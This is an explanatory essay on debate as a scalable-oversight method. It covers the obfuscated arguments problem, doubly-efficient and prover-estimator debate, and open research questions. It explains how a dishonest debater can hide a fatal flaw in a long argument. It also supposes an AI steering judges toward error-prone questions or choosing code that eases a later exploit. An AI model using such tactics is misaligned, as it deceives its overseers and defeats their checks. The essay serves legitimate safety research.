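*Debate* is meant to make up for the overseer's weakness by having two AI systems compete. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a program. One AI writes the change, and a second AI, the critic, claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the critic disputes one call to a software library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company uses a different version of the library. A person can settle the debate by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

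In the original 2018 theory of debate, a judge who runs in polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP, so debate could in principle certify that a lock is safe. One debater would claim that the lock is safe, and the other would win by naming a setting that opens it.

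The judge in this debate tries only one setting, but the second debater has to find it. If the search takes too much computation, the false claim of safety wins. Debate between real systems therefore moves the search from the judge to the second debater without removing the need for it.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Experiments with human debaters revealed the same difficulty in ordinary arguments. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

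Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a computer can easily show to be composite but that nobody has publicly factored. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent who could always identify a false one could factor the number. The keypad lock that opened for any divisor of N presented the same problem.

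The honest debater can offer a proof that the test for composite numbers works, but the dishonest one can reply that some unknown step of the proof is wrong. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could see through the dishonest argument in this example. They were more worried about physics questions, where they saw no clear difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

They also describe how to build such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, ten such subclaims have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of all being true. The argument then almost certainly contains a false step, but the debater doesn't know where it is and so can't reveal it.

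Random checks are unlikely to find a single wrong step in a million-step argument, just as random tests are unlikely to hit a rare trigger. But if an argument could fail only when at least 1 per cent of its steps were wrong, about 300 random checks would usually expose a failure. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that we can trust only arguments that are short enough for the debaters to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws don't matter. They believe that no such argument exists for many important decisions.

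### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring the first debater to write out the whole argument. The second debater points to one mistaken step, and the judge checks only that step. An argument of T steps takes each honest debater roughly T log T time, while the number of human judgements stays constant regardless of T. The honest side can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

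This rules out the trick with RSA-2048. To show that there are no factors below X, the dishonest debater would have to write out a check of every candidate, and there are far too many to check. If the debater skips some, the opponent can point to the gap.

The protocol assumes that a full argument of manageable length exists and that a person could judge each step. It also assumes that the AI systems can predict those human judgements accurately. An expert's intuition may be correct even if no such written argument supports it.

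A constant number of human answers can still be very large. People don't always agree, so one version of the protocol treats their answers as random. It needs a number of answers proportional to K², where K measures how strongly the final result depends on small changes in those answers. With the constants printed in the paper, K = 1 requires 192 × 150² × ln 100 answers about the disputed step, or about 20 million. The theorem shows how the number of answers grows, but not that the protocol is practical.

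The judge may not need to read much of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, a judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a million gates, that is 23 bits. One debater writes down the value of every gate, the other names a gate with a wrong value, and the judge reads the gate's name, its value and the values of its two inputs. The paper's general theory assumes all-powerful debaters, so it measures the judge's effort but not the computation needed to find the error.

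### Putting probabilities on the steps

Writing out everything gives up one of the main attractions of debate, that the debaters can explore just a small part of a huge argument. The 2025 protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, tries to keep this advantage. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into q subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and after d rounds of splitting, a human judges the last one.

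Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error will be about 0.01. Alice's reward depends on the size of the errors she can identify, so she earns very little.

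The main theorem has a part for each player. An honest Alice can secure an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. Against any dishonest Alice, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most

(her share of correct answers) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small margin that Bob can reduce with more computing. A second theorem covers training that reaches an equilibrium in which Alice chooses her strategy first. If she can nearly always answer every subclaim and the argument is nearly always stable, her answers are correct with probability above 1 − 5ε, for a chosen small ε.

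Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a probability e of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρe of changing. If two-thirds of a set of studies find that a drug works, the majority verdict has ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all q subclaims to be true, ρ can be as large as q. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

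The protocol rejects arguments that depend on unidentifiable steps, including true ones that have no stable version, but it doesn't find the hidden flaw. In the programming example, Alice would have to supply enough tests for the conclusion to stand even if Bob doubted each one. Bob also needs a lot of computation to get his probabilities. For q subclaims, it grows in proportion to q · 2^(3q), a factor of about 1,500 for three subclaims and 10 billion for ten, and it grows further as η shrinks.

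Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether the two AI systems will have equal abilities and whether one of them will be truthful. They show that a single untrusted AI can sometimes convince a much weaker verifier without a debate. Their main condition is again robustness, meaning that the result must stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The verifier can then check just a sample of the answers. No verifier can do this efficiently for every computation, because some results depend on every answer.

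The claim that a system has no exploit is about the least robust kind of claim, because one setting out of 2^300 can refute it. An overseer could still use these methods for claims supported by plenty of overlapping evidence, or for a safe design with a short written proof.

### Open questions

UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* asks whether Bob's strategy can run with less computation. It says the exponential-time algorithm behind his strategy is probably necessary, and asks for a proof or a counterexample. It also says that most real arguments have at least one unstable point. For example, if the debaters misread the question at the start, all the later evidence may be useless.

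Overlapping evidence helps only if its errors are independent. An AI system could offer 20 arguments that all come from the same mistaken source, and a judge might treat them as 20 separate reasons. Human judges also share biases, so asking more people may repeat an error rather than correct it. Two problems on the agenda are how to recognise independent evidence in practice and how to stop a debater from steering towards questions that people tend to get wrong.

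Another open problem arises when many answers would pass inspection. A model asked to write a program might have thousands of acceptable versions and could pick one that makes a later exploit easier. The agenda includes finding methods that would force the model to choose among the acceptable versions at random, or prove that it had not used the choice for a purpose of its own.
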